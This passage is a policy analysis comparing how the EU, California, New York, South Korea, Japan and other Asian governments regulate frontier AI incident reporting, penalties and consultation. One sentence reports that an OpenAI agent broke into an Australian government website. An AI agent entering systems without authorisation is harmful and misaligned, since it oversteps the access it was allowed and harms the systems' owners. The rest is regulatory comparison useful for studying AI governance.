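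New York's RAISE Act takes some of its key definitions from California's law, so the same attack could fall outside them too. If the attack did qualify, the developer would have 72 hours to report it. The report could be incomplete if someone else had modified the model, but Governor Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows the developer to explain the limits of what it knows. The victims couldn't sue under the act because it gives private parties no right to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

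According to Eichen's account of the rules, South Korea has the shortest deadline. But the developer would first have to accept that its model meets all three conditions. If it refused to report, the science ministry could fine it only after an investigation and an order. Because nobody was hurt in this case, the grace period makes an investigation unlikely until at least 22 January 2027.

Japan's outline has a broader trigger for reporting than California's law, because a concrete risk of serious harm is enough. It is unclear whether a developer that failed to report would face a penalty. Electricity companies report attacks under other rules, so officials would learn of the power cut and could fine a developer that then refused to answer their questions. But only the developer could tell them which accounts the attacker used and how the safeguards failed.

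On paper, South Korea would be told first and the EU could impose the largest fine. In practice, the EU's rules are the most likely to produce a report, because they cover this incident whatever its cost and penalize failure to report. The public might learn little in any of these places. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and will publish only a general report, starting in 2027.

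### How far EU rules have spread

The EU has long hoped that other countries would copy its AI law, as many did with its privacy law. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), the code could play a vital role in global governance, despite disputes over how experts drafted it.

Asian drafters have borrowed from the EU's AI Act, most openly in Vietnam and Thailand. Zhang (2026), in *Digital and AI Regulation in Asian Markets*, also sees EU influence in the risk-based approaches of South Korea and Taiwan. Her article is on the website of a company that sells compliance services and has an interest in presenting foreign rules as variations on a familiar one.

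The clauses on frontier models have travelled less well:

- **General-purpose models:** Vietnam dropped the EU-style duties before passing its law, and neither Thailand nor Malaysia is known to have proposed any.
- **The threshold:** South Korea chose 10²⁶ FLOP, the American figure, over the EU's 10²⁵.
- **Penalties:** South Korea didn't adopt fines based on worldwide revenue, and Vietnam dropped them from its draft.
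- **Deadlines:** Reports of Japan's outline mention the American deadlines but not the EU code's two to 15 days.

California has been at least as influential as the European Union on frontier AI. Haggard and McKinney note that South Korea's decree matches California's law in some important respects, and New York rewrote its own act to do the same.

Japan's planned penalty for companies that refuse to give officials information is probably the best Asian example of EU influence on frontier rules, since the ruling party's subcommittee pointed to the EU's version. The penalty would address a problem Japan already had with uncooperative companies. The Cabinet Office rejected the other half of the EU's approach, direct fines for breaking safety duties.

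Governments that face the same problem within months of each other may well write similar rules without copying one another. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require incident reports and independent evaluations of frontier models. According to ZDNet Korea, it had learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, and it thought OpenAI had disclosed too little. Japan changed course after the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

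The EU can also have influence without any Asian law copying its rules. A developer that has built an incident team to meet the EU's five-day deadline can use the same team to respond to the Japanese government. Anthropic asked Japan to accept a single evaluation and a single report that could be used in every country. If Japan agreed, the EU's paperwork could become the common format even if Asian countries did not adopt its penalties.

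### Do Asian governments learn mainly from one another?

The rival view is that Asian governments look first to their neighbours, which have similar industries and compete in the same supply chains. Voluntary texts provide good evidence of this. Singapore's model framework shaped the ASEAN guide, Taiwan's 2019 research guidelines cited Japan's principles, and Japan's economy ministry took Singapore's approach into account in a policy paper.

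But the same documents also cite the EU, the OECD and American bodies, often in the same list. Citing many organisations is an easy way to make a text look respectable, and it doesn't show whose ideas changed the wording. Japan also helped to write the OECD's principles and the G7's code, so a government in the region that cites either is partly learning from Japan.

There is little evidence so far that countries in the region learn from each other when writing binding AI law. Japan's amendment uses the term "high-performance AI" and indirect penalties, as South Korea's act does. These similarities don't prove that Japan borrowed from South Korea, and the known comparisons in Japan's papers are with European and American rules. Still, Japanese officials must know the Korean act well, and they may have preferred to cite places where more of the large developers operate.

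Taiwan and Japan both passed basic AI acts without penalties in 2025. But Taiwan's science council had published its first draft in July 2024, before Japan's study group first met, so neither could have copied the other's finished law at that stage. Taiwan's legislators also fought over issues that came from domestic politics, such as a lead authority and the use of copyrighted works.

The claim is most convincing in Southeast Asia, where officials meet regularly in ASEAN working groups and several governments have few specialists of their own. But Vietnam and Thailand looked to the EU for a model when they wanted a statute, presumably because no neighbour had a comparable law.

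### Consensus and closed doors

Japan's record only partly matches what observers sometimes say of Asian policymaking, that consensus is reached in private. Its advisers approved the 2025 report without objection, but the Cabinet Office published minutes that record members' criticisms. It also published the number of public comments and a list of the organisations that had sent some of them.

The EU's consultation involved more organisations than Japan's, with nearly 400 approved to take part. The total numbers of comments aren't comparable, because individuals sent most of Japan's, while the EU's 354 submissions came from registered participants and covered a single draft. EU participants had 27 days over Christmas to comment on the second draft, and the Japanese public also had 27 days, over the New Year.

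Elsewhere in Asia, the time allowed for comment ranged from less than a week for Japan's 2026 plan to 60 days for Taiwan's first draft. South Korea allowed 40 days for its decree and Vietnam three weeks for its bill. The range is too wide for a regional habit to explain. Governments seem to allow less time when a political deadline is close, as it was in Vietnam.

Taiwan's process was hardly consensual, since the opposition imposed a committee that the cabinet had argued against. South Korea's act passed with bipartisan support, but only after two failed attempts. The word "consensual" suits China better, because outsiders have to guess what the ministries argued about.

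Western governments also settled important points in private. The EU's negotiators reached the deal on general-purpose models in a closed session, and the experts finished the code in private. Hochul agreed the final terms of New York's bill with legislators after they had voted. The US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 with a single letter.

California has the most open record of these cases, because its committees publish an analysis of each version of a bill. Japan's record is more informative than its reputation suggests, although it does not show who said what. The EU published every draft of its code, but the public knows that Google and Microsoft used identical wording only because campaigners obtained confidential papers.
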